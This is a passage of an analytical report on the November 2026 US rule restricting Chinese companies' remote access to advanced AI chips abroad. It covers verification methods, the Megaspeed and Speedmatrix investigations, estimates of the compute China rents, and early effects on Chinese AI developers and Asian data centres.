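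An existing supplier must obtain its licence, not just apply for it, within the rule's 90-day period, which ends on 17 February 2027. Under the EAR, US agencies can take up to 90 days to decide an application, and longer if they pause the review to ask for information. A supplier that applied on 5 December 2026 might not get a decision until 5 March 2027, more than two weeks after the deadline. Anyone assessing such a supplier should ask when it applied and what it will do if BIS has not decided by the deadline.

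### Clarifications and bills in Congress

By early December 2026, BIS had apparently neither amended the rule nor published answers to questions about it. Clarifications could be slow. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS staff may need their agreement on what it means.

If the Senate passes it, the Remote Access Security Act would matter most for data centres in the United States and for chips that were already serving Chinese customers when the November 2026 rule took effect.

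Other bills deal with the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. That would help BIS find smuggled chips but would not reveal who was using a chip over a network. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced that December, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China.

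## How to check who uses the chips

Anyone who applies the November 2026 rule to a rental needs to know who the real customer is, whether the chips are where the records say, and how much computing power the customer receives. Evidence that settles one of these points may not settle the others. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a company in Beijing was using more than 300 servers with H100s in Brisbane, in a trade where customers could stay anonymous. An inspection would have confirmed that those chips were where they were supposed to be, but it might not have shown who was using them.

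### Ten possible checks

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald rated the checks by judgement rather than testing, and considered how reliably each would catch state-linked buyers, firms that hide behind shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips.

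| Check | Rating | Cost or burden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | | | |
| Export documents | Low | Review of a sample of papers | Forgery; the trail fades after resale |
| Site inspection | High | Travel, staff and physical access | Staged visits and dummy servers |
| Inspection by fixed camera | Medium | Installing secure cameras | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Time of the site's staff | Staged or AI-generated video |
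| Random requests to send in a chip | High | Shipping, secure storage, trained staff | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | No view of chips before installation |
| **Customer** | | | |
| Detailed background check | Medium | Databases and compliance staff | Hidden owners; later changes |
| Audit of the exporter's background checks | Medium | Accredited auditors | Exporters may leave customers out |
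| **Use** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Review of public records | Front companies with a plausible business |
| Audit of computing power supplied | Medium | Access to logs and bills | Customers may use several providers |

BIS could not do most of this work alone. Avellar and Grunewald consider its budget too small and its technology outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully solve the problem. They would give much of the work to accredited auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

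They also wrote before the November rule, so they treat audits of cloud customers as something BIS might need later. Providers now need similar records to show that they are below the limit.

### Who the customer is

Checks usually start with the company that signs the contract. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect the company's registration number, owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses, then check these details against US blacklists. Commercial databases can trace ownership across countries, but only for owners in their records. A search also goes out of date as soon as the provider takes on another customer.

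Company registers can identify the company that signed a contract, but not necessarily the one that uses the chips. A search for NowNaw, the intermediary between Datasection and its customer, would find a small Japanese company. NowNaw has very little capital for the sums it handles, which is a good reason to ask who is behind it. To identify the user, an investigator needs every contract in the chain from the data centre to the company whose engineers use the chips, as well as bank records that show who pays.

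A provider can see which accounts start jobs, where they connect from and who contacts its support staff, which can help it identify the user. But a customer may connect through an office or private network in another country, so a Singaporean internet address does not show that the user is Singaporean. A Beijing address does not prove that the customer is Chinese either, since a German carmaker may have engineers there. These records are most useful when they contradict the contract, for example when a supposed Indonesian retailer's administrators are all in Hangzhou.

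A provider that avoids asking is not safe, because BIS can infer "knowledge" from deliberate ignorance.

### Where the chips are

Export papers show where a seller sent the chips, and an inspector can compare the serial numbers in the papers with those in the racks. But serial numbers on labels are weak evidence. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Supermicro of deceiving inspectors with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

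Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and confirming the identity of the people who show it. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in secret key.

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. If an owner has moved 10% of a large cluster, a random sample of 29 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing:

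1 − 0.90²⁹ ≈ 95%

If the owner has moved only 1%, the inspector needs a sample of about 300.

Random return requests work on the same principle but don't require a visit. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send selected chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to normal maintenance. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operator replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. The burden could be greater for Blackwell racks, which combine several chips on one board.

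The cheapest way to monitor chips continuously is to measure how quickly they reply to a server at a known location. A signal travels through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Johor can easily reply to a server in Singapore within that time, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26 milliseconds.

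A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. A fast private line could make a distant chip look closer if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds, though the signal still cannot travel faster than light. The method also fails if someone takes control of the server that times the replies. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot reply.

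Engineers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell. The highest estimate of the yearly cost is $12.5 million, only about the ordinary price of 23 B300 servers. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

### How much computing power the customer receives

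The contract gives the number of chips a customer has reserved, while allocation logs show how many it actually received and when. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the provider use these logs and its bills to calculate each customer's total, which it would report to BIS or accredited auditors:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

This total helps the auditor estimate the size of a training run. But the limit in the November rule applies to speed, so the auditor also has to find the largest number of chips the customer could use at one time.

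A monthly bill may not show how many chips a customer had at once. Suppose a provider bills a Chinese customer for 144,000 GPU-hours on B300s in a 30-day month. If the customer had 200 chips all month, it had 10.8 million TPP, below the limit. If it had 400 chips for half the month, it had 21.6 million, far above the limit. Only a log that records allocations by the hour or day can show which happened.

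Electricity use provides a rough check on the logs. The 28 B300 servers that exceed the limit draw about 390 kilowatts, excluding cooling. A landlord that supplies several megawatts to one tenant therefore knows that the tenant has enough power to run a cluster well above the limit. Meter readings do not show who uses the cluster or which chips are in it.

Network traffic is an even weaker indicator of the amount of computing. A training cluster can run for weeks and send out little more than a file of parameters at the end, so low traffic does not mean that the chips are idle.

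A provider's logs also leave out what the customer rents elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. That would help BIS estimate how much computing power a developer rents in total, but providers would have to share sensitive customer information with their competitors.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It denies wrongdoing, and there were no known charges against it as of early December 2026. The dates below come mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), which compares the US and Singaporean accounts.

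| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Alice Huang founds Megaspeed |
| 2024 | US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US and Singaporean officials inspect it and interview Huang |
| August 2025 | Huang leaves, according to Megaspeed |
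| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that Huang committed an offence |
| 23 November 2026 | US adds Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List |

Megaspeed almost certainly dealt in restricted chips on a large scale. Evertiq cites reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) says that Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion.

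The larger figure includes deposits and loans, so the same servers may appear in it more than once, and it does not measure the chips Megaspeed bought. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that about $300 million of it consists of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

The records also show dealings with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power.

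Each amount comes to about $3.45 million per system. INF Tech's 72-chip racks cost about $3.1 million each, so these systems were probably the same kind of rack, and the deposit probably covered their full price. Paying the full price upfront is one sign of a disguised purchase, but it is not known who could move the chips or who would keep them when the contract ended.

Much less public evidence supports the allegation that Megaspeed's chips were diverted to China. The records Reuters reviewed show no hardware going there and do not identify the end users. Singapore's police established that servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and were investigating whether they went further.

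In late November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The link to Huang does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

US officials have also described Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Even if true, the claim would not show where any chip went.

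Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Its chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said a US law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company also says it cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia said it follows export controls and is cooperating with congressional investigations. Alibaba disputes the US decision to blacklist Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

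The US Justice Department leads the criminal case. Singapore is investigating possible violations of its own law through false declarations about server purchases. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

Police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They warned her, and she is barred from re-entering Singapore. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue, according to Koh (2026) in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*.

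The Singaporean finding about Huang does not clear the company. The Commerce Department can blacklist a company over a perceived risk, without a conviction, so the US listing does not prove diversion either.

Free Malaysia Today reports that Nvidia gave Megaspeed a coveted approval within four days of the company's creation. A company that new has no trading record, so a background check could cover little beyond its founders, funding and stated plans. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

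The June 2025 inspection did not publicly settle where the chips are either, because officials have not published its results. Megaspeed was still arranging a full count 17 months later. That count could do much to show where the chips are if the law firm tests working chips and publishes its findings, though Megaspeed is paying for the count.

National borders also limited the investigators. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, discussed a case in which three men faced fraud charges over servers sent to Malaysia. He said "we have no visibility beyond our borders", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. It also sought information about Supermicro in 2025, and Koh reports that it had received only limited help by November 2026.

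A lender that searched only the Entity List would have found nothing against Megaspeed until 23 November, although Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months while the decision lay with Commerce.

### Speedmatrix and Alibaba in Johor

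In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Five people told the newspaper about the arrangement, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two people said that in such deals, Alibaba promised to be a customer, Megaspeed used the promise to raise money and buy chips, and Alibaba and its own customers then used the chips remotely. This resembles an ordinary offtake contract. Such an arrangement generally needed no US licence at the time if Megaspeed really owned the chips and was not itself Chinese.

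The more serious allegation, which two people made to the newspaper, is that smugglers sometimes took chips meant for such data centres into China. The two people did not say this specifically about the Johor site, at least in Stanciuc's account. The newspaper also reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute with military ties, but said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips went there.

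YTL Power, the conglomerate's utility and data-centre company, denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). That denial does not settle whether Alibaba used chips there remotely. Alibaba called the allegations groundless and denied any military work.

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips that Speedmatrix imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). No result was known by early December. Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin only since July 2025, so its records for earlier shipments may be less complete.

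The two main allegations need different checks. Counting the working chips in Johor could show whether any are missing. An investigator would need Speedmatrix's contracts, allocation logs and login records to find out whether Alibaba used the rest. A landlord does not normally see these documents.

### Suppliers, landlords and lenders

Private companies took on more of the checking in November 2026, partly because they can refuse chips, space or money without proving that anyone broke the law. After the US blacklisted Speedmatrix, DayOne, a data-centre company with large sites in Johor, cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A landlord can easily search a blacklist, but it may already have housed a tenant's servers for years by the time the tenant is listed.

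Nvidia's reported 51% requirement applies to a provider's revenue, while the BIS limit applies to computing power. A provider with yearly sales of $1 billion could earn $490 million from Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's requirement. At the late-November index price, that would pay for about 35 times as many B300s as the BIS limit allows at one data centre. A small provider could fail Nvidia's test while supplying far less than 12 million TPP. The result also depends on whether Nvidia counts an intermediary such as NowNaw as Japanese or looks for the customer behind it.

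Later that month, Nvidia reportedly went further and told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the new rule. Yicai Global's only source for this was an unnamed senior industry insider. A pause avoids the risk of sending chips to the wrong customer, but it also stops orders from companies with no Chinese customers.

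Lenders have a similar reason to be careful. The value of a loan to a data centre company now depends on who uses the chips, because a provider without a required licence could lose both its main customer and its future chip supply. Yicai Global describes a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients that recently asked to extend its loans. The lenders delayed the extension, citing due diligence, though their exact questions are not public.

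A bank can demand better evidence than an outside investigator can. Before it releases money, it can ask the provider for the contracts with the final customer, a test of randomly chosen chips and regular access to allocation logs. But if the evidence shows that the provider obtained its chips unlawfully, the bank may break the EAR itself by continuing to finance the chips.

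## How to estimate the total compute rented

Nobody publishes how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS gave no figure when it announced the November 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best estimates for 2026 centre on about one million H100 equivalents, but the true number could be anywhere from just over half to nearly twice that.

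These estimates leave out rentals inside China. When a start-up rents from Alibaba Cloud in Hangzhou, the chips are already part of China's stock, so the rental changes who uses them but adds nothing to the national total.

### H100-equivalents

Researchers add up different chips by converting each into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same speed. ChinaTalk follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. The H20 does 296 trillion such operations a second and the H100 does 1,979 trillion:

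296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15

A hundred H20s therefore count as 15 H100-equivalents. This conversion suits training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In inference, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and when it serves only a few users at once, this reading takes most of the time. Memory speed is then the better basis for comparison, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

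| Chip | H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 gigabytes) | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| B300 in a server | 2.27 | 2.39 |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that the H200 and H100 have the same processor and differ only in memory, so they count equally when compute is measured by arithmetic performance.

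For inference, the right value for an H20 lies somewhere between the two columns' figures of 0.15 and 1.19. Arithmetic matters more when a busy provider reads the parameters once for many users, and processing a long prompt is mostly arithmetic.

China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents when chips are compared by arithmetic speed and 1.8 million when they are compared by memory speed. The difference is larger than the central estimate of all the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. All the totals below use arithmetic speed, so they describe China's capacity for training better than its capacity for inference.

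### Adding up the chips

In his count of chip supply for ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria adds the chips in China to those that Chinese companies can use abroad. The count mostly covers chips acquired by the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
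| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria could use company reports and Epoch AI's data for lawful purchases and Chinese-made chips. For remote access, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, adds up the values and repeats this many times. He based the ranges for projects in Southeast Asia, the United States, Europe and elsewhere on tender documents and press reports. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

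The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the US cloud company Oracle. One forecast put their largest Southeast Asian cluster at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 570,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Zakaria's central estimate for remote access.

The better-documented deals are much smaller. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent arranged access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. These chips, INF Tech's in Indonesia, and ByteDance's in Norway and in its planned Malaysian cluster total about 135,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of the central estimate. Most of them were still planned or delayed when last reported. The rest of the estimate depends on the Oracle cluster, projects with less evidence and the multiplier.

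Zakaria's range for the total looks too wide for a 90% range. It runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures, but all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low, or far too high, at once. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2–4.0 million. This adjustment does not narrow the range for remote access alone.

He also doubts that Chinese companies can use the overseas chips for large-scale training, because of network delay. A reader of the article disagreed, and several Chinese developers have reportedly trained models abroad, which supports the reader's view.

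### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk starts with the work that Chinese AI systems do and asks how many chips it would take:

1. Inference keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. The largest category is business customers, at about 50,000. About 300 million casual users need only 1,000.
2. Only 55% of the chips installed for inference are busy at any moment, so China needs 431,000 of them.
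3. Training takes 298 million GPU-hours a year. A training cluster runs for about four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives 2,336 hours per chip and means that China needs another 128,000 chips.
4. The two groups come to about 558,000. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divides by that share to get 2.8 million.

The total depends heavily on the utilisation rate assumed in the last step. A rate of 30% gives 1.9 million, while 10% gives 5.6 million. Corvino based this range on conversations and published opinion, and says that utilisation needs more research.

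The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for their next run. But the 20% is meant to allow for idle chips too, including training hardware between runs. The number of chips actually working at an average moment is the 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training:

298,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 34,000

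(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million

That is half of the published result and less than the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria thinks Chinese companies own, which would imply that they rent none. They clearly do rent chips, so either Corvino has missed a good deal of work or fewer than 20% of the chips are busy.

Even if we accept the method's estimate of total compute, it gives a figure for rentals only after subtracting owned chips. With 1.8 million owned chips, Corvino's range leaves between 0.1 and 3.8 million rented. The method also works poorly during a shortage, when companies run their chips harder or turn customers away. If inference grew fivefold in 2026, Corvino's formula would require about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, far more than China could plausibly add.

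### Assuming a share of US cloud capacity

King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* how much capacity Chinese companies could rent. Chip makers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and US cloud companies hold about 16 million of them. After subtracting what the leading US AI developers use and narrowing down the other buyers, King estimates that about 9 million are available to rent commercially.

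That is an upper bound on what Chinese companies rent. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the actual number is probably near it. The upper bound is a poor guide to the likely total because Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach it. Google's TPU chips also account for almost 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, while every overseas rental described earlier was for Nvidia chips.

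King also argues that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60%. The reason is that China starts from a low base, which King puts at less than 5% of what the United States owns. Suppose that Chinese companies own exactly 5% as much as the United States and rent another 3%:

3% ÷ 5% = 60%

The result depends equally on both numbers, as the table shows.

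| Chinese-owned compute, as a share of US compute | Rents 1% | Rents 3% | Rents 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +40% | +120% | +240% |
| 5% | +20% | +60% | +120% |
| 10% | +10% | +30% | +60% |

Quite different assumptions can produce a similar increase of about 60%. Zakaria's estimates for ChinaTalk imply that renting raises China's total by 56%, but the compute China owns equals 11% of the 16 million H100-equivalents at US cloud companies, and the compute it rents equals 6%. Both shares are about twice those in the worked example. Combining King's low figure for ownership with Zakaria's high figure for rentals would give an increase of more than 120%.

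Most of the rented chips belong to companies outside China, so it is easy to count them twice by mistake, once for the owner and once for the Chinese renter. If America has 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies own 5, the ratio is 20 to 1. If the Chinese companies then rent 3 of America's units, they use 8 and everyone else uses 97, so the ratio falls to about 12 to 1.

### Rented chips and new purchases

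One forecast is that China will acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, excluding rented chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.27 H100s per B300, the ratio of their 8-bit performance, that is about 730,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 340,000 to 1.4 million.

Chinese companies may thus have been renting more computing power at the start of the year than they would acquire during the whole year. Companies keep the chips they buy, but the number Chinese companies rent, about a million, could fall within months if contracts end or providers fail to get licences.

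This comparison also depends on the conversion rate. The TPP formula uses a B300's 4-bit speed, which makes it worth 3.4 H100s. At that rate, the same purchases would equal about 1.1 million H100s, slightly more than the central estimate of rentals.

### Chips counted twice

Zakaria's figure for remote access includes chips in dedicated clusters that Chinese companies build abroad. The companies may own some of these chips rather than rent them. If Nvidia's sales to China also include those chips, they appear twice in the total.

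Licensed H200s will make this problem worse, because most of the chips the US allowed each buyer had to stay outside mainland China. An Alibaba-owned H200 in Malaysia could count as a lawful purchase, as overseas capacity, or as both. Zakaria's total excludes pending H200 orders, but later estimates will have to account for them.

Smuggling can also lead to double counting. If a Malaysian provider announces a cluster for a Chinese customer and someone later moves the servers to Shenzhen, a researcher may count them once from the announcement and again from an indictment. Contracts can also overlap when one provider resells another's capacity, and they often start long before the chips arrive. The Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the capacity that US hyperscalers are building in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

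Other errors make the estimates too low. The press rarely reports small rentals from neoclouds, and Zakaria considers these rentals the least understood part of the market.

### Agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates

Zakaria and Corvino did not compare results until both had finished, so neither adjusted his number to match the other's. Corvino still warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. His method could have produced any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so a match with 2.8 million is weak evidence, even without the apparent double counting of idle time.

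Agreement on the total would be weak evidence of how much compute is rented. The total would still be 2.8 million H100-equivalents if smugglers had brought in 880,000 and Chinese companies rented 600,000, and both figures are within Zakaria's ranges.

An official figure provides a partial check on the estimate of chips inside China. Another ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, but it equals only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

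### Estimates from later in 2026

More recent estimates of the computing power China owns are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is almost 50% higher than Zakaria's figure.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags*, a December article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Including power for cooling, that would be about 900,000 H100s, or enough B300s to match the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Part of the evidence is that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that reach China through other countries can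 create this gap. Rented chips do not show up in it because they stay abroad.

For rentals, the main new estimate is the Institute for Progress forecast of October 2026. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, summarises it from a South China Morning Post report:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total available to China, H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Remote access abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
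| Remote access as a share of the total | 22% | 32% |

The institute's figure for remote access in 2026 is almost the same as Zakaria's, but the two may have relied on similar sources. The institute's estimate implies that Chinese companies own 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding the forecast purchases for 2026 to Zakaria's 1.8 million gives only about 2.5 million, so the two studies disagree much more about ownership than about rentals. The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule, which could prevent much of the growth in remote access.

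Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, does take the rule into account. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use. It projects that the US total will be 6 times the Chinese total in 2027, or 12 times if remote access, smuggling and H200 sales are all strictly limited. If the US total is the same in both cases, those three channels supply half of the Chinese total without the limits. Rentals alone must therefore supply less than half, which is consistent with the institute's 32%.

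SemiAnalysis also tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is the value of rental contracts, it would pay for about 200,000 B300s for one year at the late-November index price, or 40,000 for five years. A researcher needs to know how long the contracts last to convert their value into a number of chips.

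### Disclosures that would narrow the range

The most useful disclosure would be the size of the Oracle cluster and ByteDance's share of it. Zakaria asked the four largest US cloud companies what percentage of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. King knows of no provider that shares this figure with the US government.

Better data on smuggling would help almost as much, since the range for smuggled chips is nearly as wide as the one for rentals. Satellite images can help establish what China owns. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used them to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. Similar images of Johor could show how large a data centre is, but not who rents the chips inside.

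Licence applications under the November rule could give BIS a much better count than any outside researcher has. A million H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion. To keep them below the limit of 12 million TPP per data centre, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected sites. Most of what they rent abroad must therefore be in clusters that need a licence, unless the customer uses them for recommendations or the chips are in the United States. US law generally keeps individual applications confidential, but BIS could publish the combined TPP without naming any company.

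## The effects of the new rule and the dispute over it

By 5 December 2026, the November rule had been in force for 16 days. One Chinese developer had dropped a large overseas rental, banks were holding back loans to Asian data centres, and governments had begun to respond. It was too early to see any effect on Chinese models, and several changes that people blame on the rule began before it.

### Moonshot's cancelled deal and release forecast

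Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia is the clearest early effect of the rule. The Information, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the company gave up $150 million of access to Blackwell chips in the week BIS announced the rule. The Indonesian provider could have applied for a licence, but a decision might have taken three months or more, and the prospect of that wait was apparently enough to end the deal.

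Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The successor to Kimi K3 would then arrive in mid-2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

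The forecast implies that Moonshot depends heavily on foreign chips. If computing power alone set the pace, and each model needed the same amount, then:

new interval = old interval ÷ (1 − share of computing power lost)

Moonshot would have to lose half its computing power for the interval between its models to double from six months to a year. A developer that rented 23% of its computing power abroad and lost all of it would wait just under eight months between models. That share is one estimate for China as a whole. If computing takes up only three of the six months and the other work cannot speed up, Moonshot would have to lose two-thirds of its computing power for the interval to double.

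Cornelißen also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. That fits the forecast. But it is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Moonshot trained K3 on Alibaba's cloud, unless Alibaba's chips were also abroad. The forecast is a worst case, because BIS may grant some licences.

### Z.AI's delay and distillation

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. One person familiar with the project told Reuters that the delay was partly due to US companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

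In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Moonshot has responded by turning to models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which also relies on Reuters.

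Z.AI had already missed its November target, a delay the sources link to distillation. It then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but in early December this further delay was still a prediction.

The rule and the action by US developers can make each other worse, although The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also treats them as separate pressures. For example, a developer that loses access to a stronger model's answers can have its own model write many answers and keep the best ones, but that takes more chips. If GLM-5.5 appears in spring 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

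Better model design may make up for some of the lost computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says the new design performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. GLM-5.5 would have roughly three trillion.

### Asian data centres and their lenders

Asian cloud companies that had counted on Chinese customers began looking for American ones. Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute told The Business Times that providers in the region had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". He would not name the sellers or the buyers. Jain's company is building an exchange for computing capacity, so it stands to gain from this trade. SemiAnalysis put delayed and cancelled cloud business at $12.58 billion, which is consistent with Jain's account.

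American customers could use much of this capacity for training, since network delay hardly affects a training run. Their use would also not count towards the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies.

Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, has made the fullest assessment of who could lose money. She estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity now operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The known share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63%. These figures probably include ordinary servers for shops and video apps, in which case they overstate the rule's reach.

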